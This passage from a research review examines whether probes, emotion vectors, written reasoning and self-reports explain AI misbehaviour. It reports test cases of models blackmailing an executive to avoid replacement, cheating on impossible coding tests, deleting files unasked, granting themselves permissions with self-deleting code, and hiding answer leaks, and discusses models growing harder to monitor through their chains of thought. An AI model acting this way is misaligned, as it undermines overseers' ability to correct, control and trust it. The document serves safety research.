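There also seems to be more than one way to make the model deceive. Luikham compared the directions for instructed and uninstructed deception at the last token of the prompt, a few layers above those used for steering, and found them almost perpendicular. Steering along either direction still changed how much the model deceived. Adding the instructed direction may work rather like inserting an order to deceive. A model can obey such an order and still deceive by a different process when nobody has given one.

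*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports a test of a detector that looked for signs of deception in AI agents before they acted and triggered steering when it found them. Moderate steering raised the share of honest outcomes above its starting level of 50%. Stronger steering reduced dishonesty further but produced more invalid outcomes. The researchers describe the signals as predictors of behaviour, not direct evidence of an intention to deceive, and think more precise interventions are needed to isolate the cause.

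*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) found that, in smaller models, a probe trained on one model family detected lies in two others with an average AUROC of 0.933. But adding the probe's direction to the model's activations in eight honest cases produced no coherent lies, and subtracting it in eight deceptive cases produced no true answers. These samples are small, and because adding the direction made the output incoherent, the intervention may have damaged the model instead of testing whether the direction causes lying.

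A null result from ablating one direction may also show little, because a model can encode deception in many. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that encoded deception, removed it and searched again. They found between 20 and nearly 100 such directions, depending on the model.

### The case for detection alone

Some researchers want a probe to detect deception and do not need it to explain anything. A smoke alarm is useful in the same way, because smoke indicates a fire without causing it. Gupta and colleagues want much stronger evidence for causal claims about deception, but they agree that a feature that fails a steering test may still be useful for detection.

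*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) shows how a probe can be useful without explaining anything. Its probes detect conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers trained the probes on artificial conversations, after filtering out examples in which single words such as "trivial" revealed the label. On other datasets, many of them from real users, the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, using roughly a millionth of the computation.

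The best probe caught only about 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with about 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore do not recommend using probes alone where a false alarm would directly affect a user. They propose using a probe to score every conversation and a larger model to review those with scores in the uncertain middle range. For a fixed computing budget, this combination can work better than either method alone. The probe can be used this way whether or not the direction influences the model, because it is only used to select conversations for review.

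The same argument supports using deception probes to choose which answers to investigate. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors, and accept that a probe might fulfil it by detecting general misbehaviour. Someone who uses a probe this way cannot claim that the model misled the user because of whatever the probe detected, or that a low score means the model is honest. The claim about low scores belongs to what Cooney and colleagues call the "strong hope", that detectors could support confident claims about a model's beliefs. If developers change a model and its scores fall, that alone does not show that it deceives less, just as suppressing extra heartbeats did not show that patients were safer.

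People can test a smoke alarm because they can see whether there is a fire. Similarly, they can test a probe for high-stakes conversations because they can usually tell whether a conversation is high-stakes by reading it. But they cannot tell whether a model's statement "I do not know the answer" is a lie just by reading it. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that using probes without understanding the model postpones the work of understanding it until someone has to validate the probes. That work is small for high-stakes conversations, but the essay argues that validating probes for hidden deception will require either a better understanding of the model's internal mechanisms or better ways to establish from its behaviour when it is deceiving.

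## Emotion representations that predict misbehaviour

Researchers have rarely tested whether the direction that a deception probe reads also influences the model's behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran this kind of test on activation patterns that correspond to emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern for desperation tends to be strong when the model misbehaves in certain tests, and adding it to the activations makes the misbehaviour much more common. The pattern therefore passes a steering test, which Barez and colleagues describe as a causality test for probes. Researchers still disagree about whether desperation explains the misbehaviour.

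Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", but they do not claim that it feels anything. They mean that an internal representation of an emotion's concept causes the model to behave as a person might under the influence of that emotion.

### Deriving the emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories in all. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, at a layer about two thirds of the way up. If m(e) is the average for emotion e and M is the average across emotions, the emotion vector is

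v(e) = m(e) − M

They also removed from each vector the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral conversations. Each resulting vector can be used as a probe or a steering direction.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In messages that differed only in how much Tylenol the user reported taking, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to dangerous levels. The vectors mostly track whichever character's emotion is relevant to the words the model is about to write, and they do not seem to track a lasting mood.

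Every emotion appears with every topic, so differences between topics cannot produce the vectors. The reasoning probe lacked this control, because each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset. But the story instructions prohibited naming the emotion and asked for it to be conveyed through means including behaviour, dialogue, thoughts and "situational context". In a story about an eviction notice, a desperate tenant probably has no savings and nowhere to go, while a relieved one may have been hoping to leave. The "desperate" vector could therefore represent desperation, having no way out, or both. The list of emotions includes "trapped", "stuck" and "safe", which describe situations as much as feelings.

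### Blackmail and cheating

In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that an executive is about to replace it or restrict its access, and that the same executive is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test so readily that it never attempted blackmail.

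The researchers ran six versions of the prompt 50 times each. Before the model had written anything, the "desperate" vector was already more active, and the "calm" vector less active, on the prompts that led to the most blackmail. At that point the activations are the same in all 50 runs of a prompt, so this comparison has only six data points and cannot explain why one run of a prompt ended in blackmail and another did not.

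The other test used seven programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. One task asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The model can cheat by using a formula that immediately gives the sum of evenly spaced numbers, which the test lists contain, but gives wrong answers for other lists. The table shows the effect of steering at 5% of the typical size of the activations.

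| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with the strongest steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with the strongest steering towards it.

Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both lowered the rate of blackmail, so the increase is not simply the effect of disturbing the model with any emotion vector. The decreases are weaker evidence, since several quite different vectors produced them. A lower rate of blackmail is also not always an improvement. Strong steering towards "angry" reduced blackmail partly because the model told the whole company about the affair instead, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. In a separate test,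 steering towards "calm" also made the model more likely to go along with users' false beliefs.

Sofroniew and colleagues say many other representations probably contribute to blackmail and cheating. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests monitoring emotion vectors for early warnings of misbehaviour.

### When positive emotions accompany the misbehaviour

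Anthropic also used emotion vectors in testing Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and reported the tests in the model's April 2026 system card. Some of these tests concerned destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked the model to delete or changing a live database in response to a question. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action and had an earlier version of the model continue them.

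Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act and negative ones push it to stop and think.

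Someone who had learned from the blackmail test that calm is a good sign could therefore misread Mythos Preview. The relation between emotion representations and misbehaviour can also vary with model size. *Under Pressure* (2026), a pilot study with only four prompts, found that adding a "pressure" direction raised the chance of a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7% in a model with 2 billion parameters, but lowered it from 15.8% to 11.8% in one with 0.8 billion.

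The effect of steering also depends on its strength. Anthropic found a feature in Mythos Preview that represents unsafe and risky code, and tested it on a transcript in which the model had searched for passwords and other credentials it was not supposed to have. Subtracting the feature reduced the searching because the model did the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced it, but because the model refused to continue. In some other settings, adding a little of such a feature increased misbehaviour and adding more reduced it. A result at one strength is therefore weak evidence of what the feature does at other strengths.

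The system card also describes cases where Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task. In one, it tried to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. The "desperate" vector became more active as its attempts failed, and less active once it settled for proving a trivial special case. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as it presented its final proof, which was wrong. In some other cases, negative emotion vectors became more active before the model cheated. These transcripts were unsteered, so they do not show what caused the cheating.

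### The situation-representation hypothesis

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes another reading of these results. The model may represent kinds of situation, such as having few options left or being watched after breaking a rule, and then do what usually follows in such situations in its training data. Human writers describe people with no way out as desperate, so a direction derived from stories about desperation will overlap with the representation of having no way out. The two hypotheses are:

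- **Functional emotions:** situation → representation of desperation → misbehaviour
- **Situational contexts:** activity of the "desperate" vector ← representation of the situation → misbehaviour

On the situational hypothesis, the vector is like a barometer, except that moving its needle also changes the air pressure a little. Peiris points out that under both hypotheses, emotion vectors should be active in emotional passages and steering along them should change behaviour.

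The functional-emotions hypothesis offers a natural explanation for the changes in the model's style. The model wrote in capitals and interrupted itself when steered away from "calm", and it exposed the affair in a rage when steered strongly towards "angry". A change in how many options the model represents would not obviously produce either behaviour.

Peiris thinks the situational hypothesis explains other results better. Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, yet both made Mythos Preview more careful, perhaps because both suggest a situation that calls for care. Steering towards "desperate" made Sonnet 4.5 cheat on the list task, though its writing showed no sign of desperation. Activation of the "satisfied" vector rose even though the proof was wrong.

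These arguments are suggestive, but not all are strong. People can be satisfied with a wrong proof if they think it is right, and desperate people can act calmly. In the blackmail test, steering towards "desperate" did make the model's reasoning frantic. Peiris also writes that steering with desperation changed the tone of the output but not the outcome, whereas on the list task it changed the outcome but not the tone.

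Peiris argues more broadly that the functional-emotions hypothesis needs a different explanation for each kind of misbehaviour, with desperation leading to cheating and positive emotions leading to destructive actions. Peiris says adding an emotion for each new case makes the hypothesis hard to refute. But the situational hypothesis has the same weakness, because one can describe a suitable situation after seeing almost any result. It would be easier to test if its supporters listed the situations and their expected effects beforehand.

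### Peiris's proposed test

The system card describes two rare episodes in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview covered up what they had done. In one, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using code designed to delete itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to its task, used it, and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Features related to concealment and manipulation were active in both, but Peiris notes that the card reports no emotion-vector readings for either episode.

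The main test would be to take those readings. If the emotion vectors stay flat while the concealment features are active, Peiris would conclude that the relevant structure lies outside the emotion vectors. If the two move together, the emotional interpretation remains viable. Peiris also suggests looking for features related to cheating in the failed tasks. If these become active before or at the same time as the "desperate" vector, Peiris would consider desperation a correlate of the situation, not a cause of the cheating.

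If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss some concealment. But this would not show what caused the blackmail in another model, since concealment and blackmail may have different causes. If the emotion vectors did move with the concealment features, the situational hypothesis could explain that too, by overlap.

The argument from timing is weaker. If the situation makes the model represent desperation, and this representation leads to cheating, we should expect the situation to come first. Similarly, the valve on the tank sticks before the pressure drops, but the drop still causes the pump to shut down. Peiris accepts that finding the right description of the model's representations would take further interventions.

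The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that emotions also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, and that Anthropic has not shown this in Claude. They think the vectors are better described as representing the meaning of emotional concepts. This is a reason not to call the vectors emotions, but it does not decide between Peiris's two hypotheses, because a representation of the concept of desperation could still cause blackmail.

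### Fat-handed interventions

An intervention is "fat-handed" if it changes several variables at once, like a thick finger that presses two keys. The drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial were fat-handed, since they both suppressed extra heartbeats and slowed the heart's electrical signals. Steering can be fat-handed even when it adds only one direction, because directions overlap.

Suppose a model has only two activations. The direction (1, 0) represents having few options left, and (0.6, 0.8) is the emotion vector for desperation. Their cosine, which measures how closely they align, is 0.6. Suppose also that the model's tendency to cheat equals the first activation, so it depends only on having few options left. Adding 5 units of the emotion vector adds (3, 4) to the activations and raises the tendency to cheat by 3, although desperation has no influence on cheating.

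Steering along the emotion vector should increase cheating under either hypothesis, so it cannot distinguish them. We can distinguish them by steering along the part of each direction that does not overlap with the other. Subtracting the overlap from the emotion vector leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) when rescaled to length 1. Subtracting it from the situation direction and rescaling gives (0.8, −0.6). The table shows how much steering by 5 units along each direction would change the tendency to cheat.

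| Direction added | If only the situation matters | If only the emotion matters |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 5 |
| Situation (1, 0) | 5 | 3 |
| Emotion without overlap (0, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| Situation without overlap (0.8, −0.6) | 4 | 0 |

For this test, researchers would need to derive the situation direction independently of emotion, for example from stories in which some trapped characters are calm and some desperate characters have plenty of options. The result for the emotion direction, with its overlap with the situation direction removed, would be easier to interpret than the result for the situation direction. If the model works out desperation from the situation in later layers, adding the situation direction could increase cheating even if the functional-emotions hypothesis is true.

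### Detecting, steering and silencing

Researchers can use a direction in three separate ways: to detect a behaviour, to change it through steering, and to "silence" it through ablation, which is meant to test whether the model depends on the direction.

In the example, suppose the activations are (2, 1). The emotion reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and removing that component leaves (0.8, −0.6). The tendency to cheat falls from 2 to 0.8, even though only the situation affects it. If the activations are (2, −1.5) instead, the emotion reading is zero, so a monitor detects nothing and ablation changes nothing. The tendency to cheat is still 2, and steering along the emotion vector would raise it. An overlapping direction can therefore pass the silencing test in some cases and fail it in others.

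In April 2026, an independent researcher compared detecting, steering and silencing a behaviour, using directions for refusal and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four families of models. Directions that detected and steered a behaviour often failed to silence it. In Gemma 2, removing the difference between the average activations for the two classes raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Removing a new direction, derived after taking out the largest pattern of variation within the classes, lowered the rate by 17 points. A procedure for choosing between such directions found one that silenced the behaviour in 17 of 22 tests and gave a warning in the other 5.

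The study has one author and covers two behaviours, and the author set the procedure's threshold using the same 22 tests. It counts a direction as causal if removing it significantly changes the behaviour in the expected way, so the 17 successes could include directions that merely overlap with the cause. The 5 alarms do not prove those directions were irrelevant, because other parts of a model can sometimes restore what an ablation removes. The study is still a good reason not to treat successful steering as proof that a model relies on a direction.

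### Overlap in real models

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured this kind of overlap in two small Qwen models that judged whether texts were positive or negative. They derived an emotion direction from texts labelled with positive and negative emotions, and a separate sentiment direction from texts labelled positive or negative. If the emotion direction worked only through its overlap with the sentiment direction, and effects added up, the ratio of its steering effect to that of the sentiment direction should equal the cosine between the two directions.

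| Model size and texts | Cosine | Relative steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, film reviews | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 billion parameters, film reviews | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, tweets | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 3 billion parameters, tweets | 0.66 | 0.93 |

Overlap between the emotion and sentiment directions explains the results on film reviews fairly well. On tweets, the emotion direction did almost as well as the sentiment direction, so it must also have changed something else that the model uses. This may have been emotion, but it could also have been a part of sentiment that the sentiment direction misses, since that direction is only an estimate of what the model uses.

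Khan and colleagues also ablated the emotion directions. Removing all of them lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 and 9.7 percentage points in the two models, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than one point. But removing the emotion directions also changed the activations much more. When the researchers removed only enough of them to match the size of the random change, accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than it did with random directions. On film reviews the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, which were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish "a uniquely emotional mechanism".

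Random directions are a weak comparison because, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, they barely overlap with anything the model uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a direction for a particular task with other kinds of directions of the same size. In a Llama model, the task's own direction had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and none of the others exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, its effect was 0.54 and a random direction's was 0.18, but three comparison directions with meaningful structure scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Testing only against random directions would have made the Qwen result look specific to the task.

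*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour, so a vector's effect alone does not show what it represents. In the two-activation example, adding (3, 4), (3, 0) or (3, −4) raises the tendency to cheat by 3, but the first increases the emotion reading by 5 and the last reduces it by 1.4. In the blackmail test, the other emotion vectors were a stricter comparison than random directions would have been. A direction for having no way out, taken from stories whose characters stay calm, would be stricter still.

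## Written reasoning and self-reports as evidence of why a model acted

Before they answer, many language models now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language, and AI companies monitor these passages for signs of misbehaviour. Unlike an emotion vector, which is a list of numbers that researchers have to interpret, a chain of thought seems to need no interpretation. If a model writes that it cannot solve a programming task and will cheat, and then cheats, the text looks like both a warning of the cheating and an explanation for it.

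The text and the answer could be connected in two ways:

- question → written steps → answer
- written steps ← decision already formed → answer

In the first structure, the written steps are part of the computation. A model produces each token from the ones before it, so it can use an intermediate result it has written, much as people use numbers on scratch paper. In the second, the answer is in effect fixed before the model starts to write. The text is then a rationalisation, which can predict the answer without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm.

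A piece of text, unlike a barometer reading, can correctly describe a cause without being one. A witness's statement did not cause a car crash, but it may explain why the crash happened. Written reasoning steps that produced an answer may also leave out something else that influenced it. Whether the text contributed to the answer and whether it gives a full and accurate account are therefore separate questions.

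### Testing whether the written steps matter

One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to edit the reasoning. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 6 + 5, writes that 17 × 6 = 102, and then answers 107. If a researcher changes 102 to 112 and the answer becomes 117, the answer depends on the written step. If the answer is still 107, the model may have computed it earlier, or it may have corrected the error. Goel and colleagues saw both wrong answers and recoveries when they inserted false results in arithmetic problems.

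Another test is to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) does this at 20 evenly spaced points in each chain of thought to find the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer stops changing. It cites several studies from 2026 in which models often settled on an answer well before the reasoning ended. Whatever a model writes after settling on an answer may be rationalisation, even if the earlier steps were essential.

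Researchers can also try to predict the answer before the reasoning begins, most simply by making the model answer without writing anything first. If the answer is the same, the model did not need the reasoning, but it may still have used it, just as someone who could do a sum in their head may do it on paper. A correct prediction also doesn't prove that the model had already decided, because on an easy question any sensible reasoning would lead to the same answer.

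Researchers can test whether written reasoning is complete by adding a cue to the prompt that is known to sway the answer, such as "I think the answer is A", and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues found reasoning that systematically omitted such influences, and that Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned the hints they used in only a minority of cases.

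In 2025, Emmons and colleagues proposed that these omissions happen because the models did not need to reason. A model that can pick the hinted answer immediately can write any justification for it. They argued that a monitor can rely on the text when the model cannot reach the answer without reasoning.

### Necessary reasoning that omits an influence

Bürger and colleagues tested this proposal. They thought dividing reasoning into necessary and unnecessary was too coarse, so they distinguished four levels of necessity. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient, and a monitor has to work out whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

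- **Level 0:** The model may not need reasoning to reach the diagnosis.
- **Level 1:** It needs reasoning to reach the diagnosis, but perhaps not to take account of age. For example, it may need to convert the laboratory values into familiar units, after which it can allow for age in a single step.
- **Level 2:** It needs reasoning to take account of age, but the influence of age may be spread thinly over steps that are mainly about other things.
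- **Level 3.m:** It needs at least m consecutive steps of computation devoted mainly to age.

To measure an influence, they compared responses to prompts that included a fact about the patient with responses to prompts that left it out. If p is the share of correct diagnoses with the fact and q is the share without it, then

R = (p − q) / p

is the smallest share of correct diagnoses that the fact must have influenced. Suppose that a model is right in 500 of 1,000 responses when the prompt gives the patient's sex, and in 400 of 1,000 when it does not. Then R is 0.2, because about 100 of the 500 correct diagnoses would not have occurred without the information. The true share may be higher, since the patient's sex may also have influenced diagnoses that the model could have reached by other means. Bürger and colleagues then divided the share of correct responses whose reasoning used the fact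 by R. If the reasoning used the patient's sex in 2% of correct responses, the score would be 0.1. Any score below 1 counts as a failure, because the text cites the influence less often than it must have occurred.

They chose tasks with many possible answers, so that a model would rarely guess correctly. One task was to classify patients into 10 thyroid conditions using 22 facts about each patient. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it. A second language model judged whether the reasoning used a fact, because models often restate every fact at the start and then ignore some. This second model agreed with human labels about 93% to 95% of the time.

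On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never cited either, even though the model could not have reached these diagnoses without reasoning. These percentages are averages over patients for whom the fact raised the rate of correct diagnoses by more than 8 percentage points, so the influence across all patients was probably smaller. On a second medical task, with 48 possible diagnoses, the reasoning also tended to omit the influence of sex and age.

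These results rule out the explanation that the model already had the diagnosis and made up reasons for it. But the patient's sex might have affected the answer separately, after the reasoning had done its work. To check, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, and held both the words and the associated activations fixed. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt and made the model answer at the point where it had settled on a diagnosis. This had only about 7% of the usual effect. For the thyroxine entry, the figure was about 14%. Most of the influence therefore seems to pass through the reasoning:

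patient's sex → reasoning → diagnosis

The researchers fixed the activations as well as the words, so the reasoning's influence on the diagnosis could come from the wording or from computation that a reader cannot see. Either way, the reasoning contributes to the diagnosis but gives an incomplete account of it.

Bürger and colleagues offer three hypotheses about the omissions:

- The fact subtly biases the reasoning towards one answer.
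- The model uses the fact implicitly. For example, normal laboratory values may differ between men and women, and the model may apply the right range without mentioning the patient's sex.
- The model explicitly reasons about the fact internally but does not write this down.

Implicit use would be fairly harmless in a diagnosis, since a doctor who applies the normal range for women may not mention it either. Explicit reasoning that the model never writes down would be much more worrying. The experiments do not distinguish between the hypotheses, and Bürger and colleagues add that all three could also explain omissions when reasoning is unnecessary. In two small models, some of the omitted hints changed the answer only when the model reasoned, so rationalisation may not explain even the standard hint results.

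The method cannot show why the model gave one particular diagnosis. If a researcher removes the patient's sex and runs the model again, even with the same random seed, small differences in the early tokens can change the rest of the response. A different answer may therefore be due to chance rather than to the missing information. As with the soldiers who developed leukaemia after the atomic test, the figures can show that a factor contributed to some of the cases without showing which ones. The score is also flawed because a model that cited every fact in every response would score perfectly.

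Bürger and colleagues still expect written reasoning to be informative at Level 3.m if m is large enough. They think Emmons and colleagues, who found almost no monitoring failures, were very probably testing tasks of this kind. An elaborate plan to cheat might require many steps of reasoning about cheating, but a model could decide to copy the expected test results into its program without any such reasoning. This is plausible, but the new experiments covered only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters.

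### Monitoring written reasoning in late 2026

Incomplete reasoning can still be a very useful indicator. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one AI agent to review both the actions and the reasoning of another.

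The institute has tested whether this will keep working. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning. In mathematics, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best of the models tested before it. Problems that once required written reasoning are therefore moving to Level 0, where the text may be only a rationalisation.

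Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning contains when instructed to, though OpenAI had earlier found that they struggled with this. They still have difficulty sustaining that control over tens of thousands of words, and the institute has no figures on how often they exercise it in ordinary use.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied the causes of both trends at OpenAI. Models got better at reasoning without writing as they got better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and a model that could solve a problem silently may still write out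 its real reasoning. But they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that OpenAI has neglected another possible cause: training data may now include many examples of AI companies monitoring the chain of thought.

Developers can also make written reasoning a less reliable indicator by training on it, because rewarding a model for acceptable reasoning may change what it writes without changing what it does. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning text while training several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but it expects that strong enough training pressure would cause one, and it tries to avoid such grading.

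### Asking a model how it behaves

Developers cannot test a model in every situation, so they may simply ask it what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, describe the answer and the behaviour as two branches from one shared disposition:

self-description ← disposition → behaviour

On the left branch, the model has to understand the question, access information about its own disposition and report it. On the right, the disposition, the situation and chance produce the behaviour that researchers measure. A self-description of this kind does not cause the behaviour, but it could correctly describe the causes if the model carries out the steps on the left branch successfully.

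Blandfort and Pawar tested this on nine sets of behaviours, including lying under pressure, misusing tools and cheating for a higher score. One set measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user insisted on a different one. They asked nine models to predict their own rates, testing three of them both with and without reasoning. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. They also asked each model the same questions about capable AI agents in general.

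| What the model was given | Answers about itself | Answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The exact questions helped, but asking about the model itself did not. The last column has an advantage because averaging over several models cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison matches each model's answers with the behaviour of one model at a time. In that comparison, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

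If all the models behaved alike, there would be nothing specific to know about any one of them, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliably measured variation in behaviour was specific to the model. The share was about 4% for factual knowledge and about 97% for whether an agent broke company policy. A failure of self-knowledge is therefore much more informative when it concerns policy violations.

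The average behaviour of the other models was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.53. After controlling for this average, self-descriptions based only on a description of the situation added no detectable predictive power. Those based on the exact questions added a little, with a remaining correlation of 0.12. This could come from self-knowledge or from a reading of the questions that the other models' average doesn't capture.

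Several controls rule out simpler explanations for the poor predictions:

- **Noisy measurements.** Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases where the measured behaviour was too unreliable to predict.
- **Unstable answers.** The models gave much the same answers when asked again.
- **Vague questions.** On tests with a single exchange, the models saw exactly the questions that the researchers had used to measure them.
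- **Reluctance to confess.** In one version, six models reported only how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, without saying which. This did not improve the predictions.

The controls do not rule out every other explanation. A model might behave differently because it recognises a test, and the researchers cannot fully distinguish a model's ignorance from strategic misreporting. On tests with many exchanges, the models may also have failed because long interactions are hard to forecast.

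Naming the model did change its answers consistently. When predicting rates of harmful behaviour from a description, models gave rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. They predicted higher rates for themselves on factual knowledge, where a high rate is good. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, but both differences fit a flattering bias. They suggest that models answer from a general picture of AI assistants learned from text. If so, a model's predictions about itself would depend very little on its own disposition, and "I would not do that" would be little reassurance.

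Training can improve some self-predictions. After training on records of its own responses, Llama 3.3 70B predicted properties of its response to a single prompt with 73.6% accuracy, up from 45.8%. But the correlation between its self-descriptions and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Training a model on its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the model may learn to describe its earlier behaviour rather than its current behaviour.

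### Explanations given after the answer

A model can also explain an answer it has already given. It produces this explanation in a later computation, which might draw on whatever caused the answer or might construct a plausible reason from the question and answer alone. Eftekharizadeh proposes a standard of evidence for deciding which of these happened.

The experiments introduced a known cause by stating in the prompt, before each multiple-choice question, that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, the models mentioned the expert in only 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of explanations. Mentioning the expert was also a poor sign of influence. The model that did so most often was more likely to mention the expert when it had not followed the expert's choice (16.7%)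 than when it had (3.1%).

The cue could have shaped the explanation without appearing in it, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether the explanation drew on the cue. Eftekharizadeh argues that three common kinds of evidence can each look favourable for reasons unrelated to the cue, and pairs each with a control.

| Favourable evidence | Why it may mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
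| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | They may matter for any fluent text | Other components of similar type and general importance |
| Copying activations from the answering stage changes the explanation | Any foreign activations might change it | Activations copied from a run with a different cue |
| Removing a direction that identifies the cue changes the explanation | The fitting procedure might produce an influential direction anyway | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels |

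Copying in activations from a run with the original cue moved the model's output by 0.194 on the scale used. Copying them from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting activations, whichever cue they carried. Without this control, the first result would look like evidence that the explanation depends on the cue.

The direction test gave its strongest result in Llama 3.2 3B, where the fitted directions reconstructed 95% of the variation in activations between cues. Removing the relevant direction had a larger effect than removing random directions with similar geometry. But directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, too much to meet the standard, which requires a share clearly below half. The effect was also only 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the cue itself.

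A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, met the standard on one measure, in which the researcher replaced the cue's component of the activations instead of removing it. But this replacement changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random one, which could account for the result. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, so the explanation might have depended on that agreement rather than on which option the expert had named.

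Under the standard, a failed control means only that causal access is "not established". This is the right conclusion because the main test changed only one direction at one token. The words of the cue stayed in the prompt, so the explanation could have drawn on them by many other routes. Even a clear pass would not show that the explanation is accurate, since a model could use the expert's opinion to write a more persuasive justification that never mentions the expert.

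## Standards for calling a signal an explanation, and how they have been tested

Eftekharizadeh's controls test whether a model's explanation drew on one planted cue. Philosophers and AI researchers have also proposed general standards for what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour. Some of these standards require a causal mechanism, while others require only that a claim match the evidence for it. One group would rather judge research by what people can do with it.

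### Causal mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as the search for explanations with four properties:

- **Model-level.** The explanation concerns the network itself, not a larger system built around it.
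- **Ontic.** It cites things that exist in the network instead of convenient idealisations.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
- **Falsifiable.** Evidence could show that it is wrong.

They contrast this with Salmon's statistical-relevance model, which they read as saying that anything that changes the probability of an outcome explains it. On that reading, shark attacks would help explain ice cream sales, because both rise in hot weather. This is a little unfair to Salmon, whose screening-off rule would exclude shark attacks once we know the temperature. But the causal standard excludes them without such a rule.

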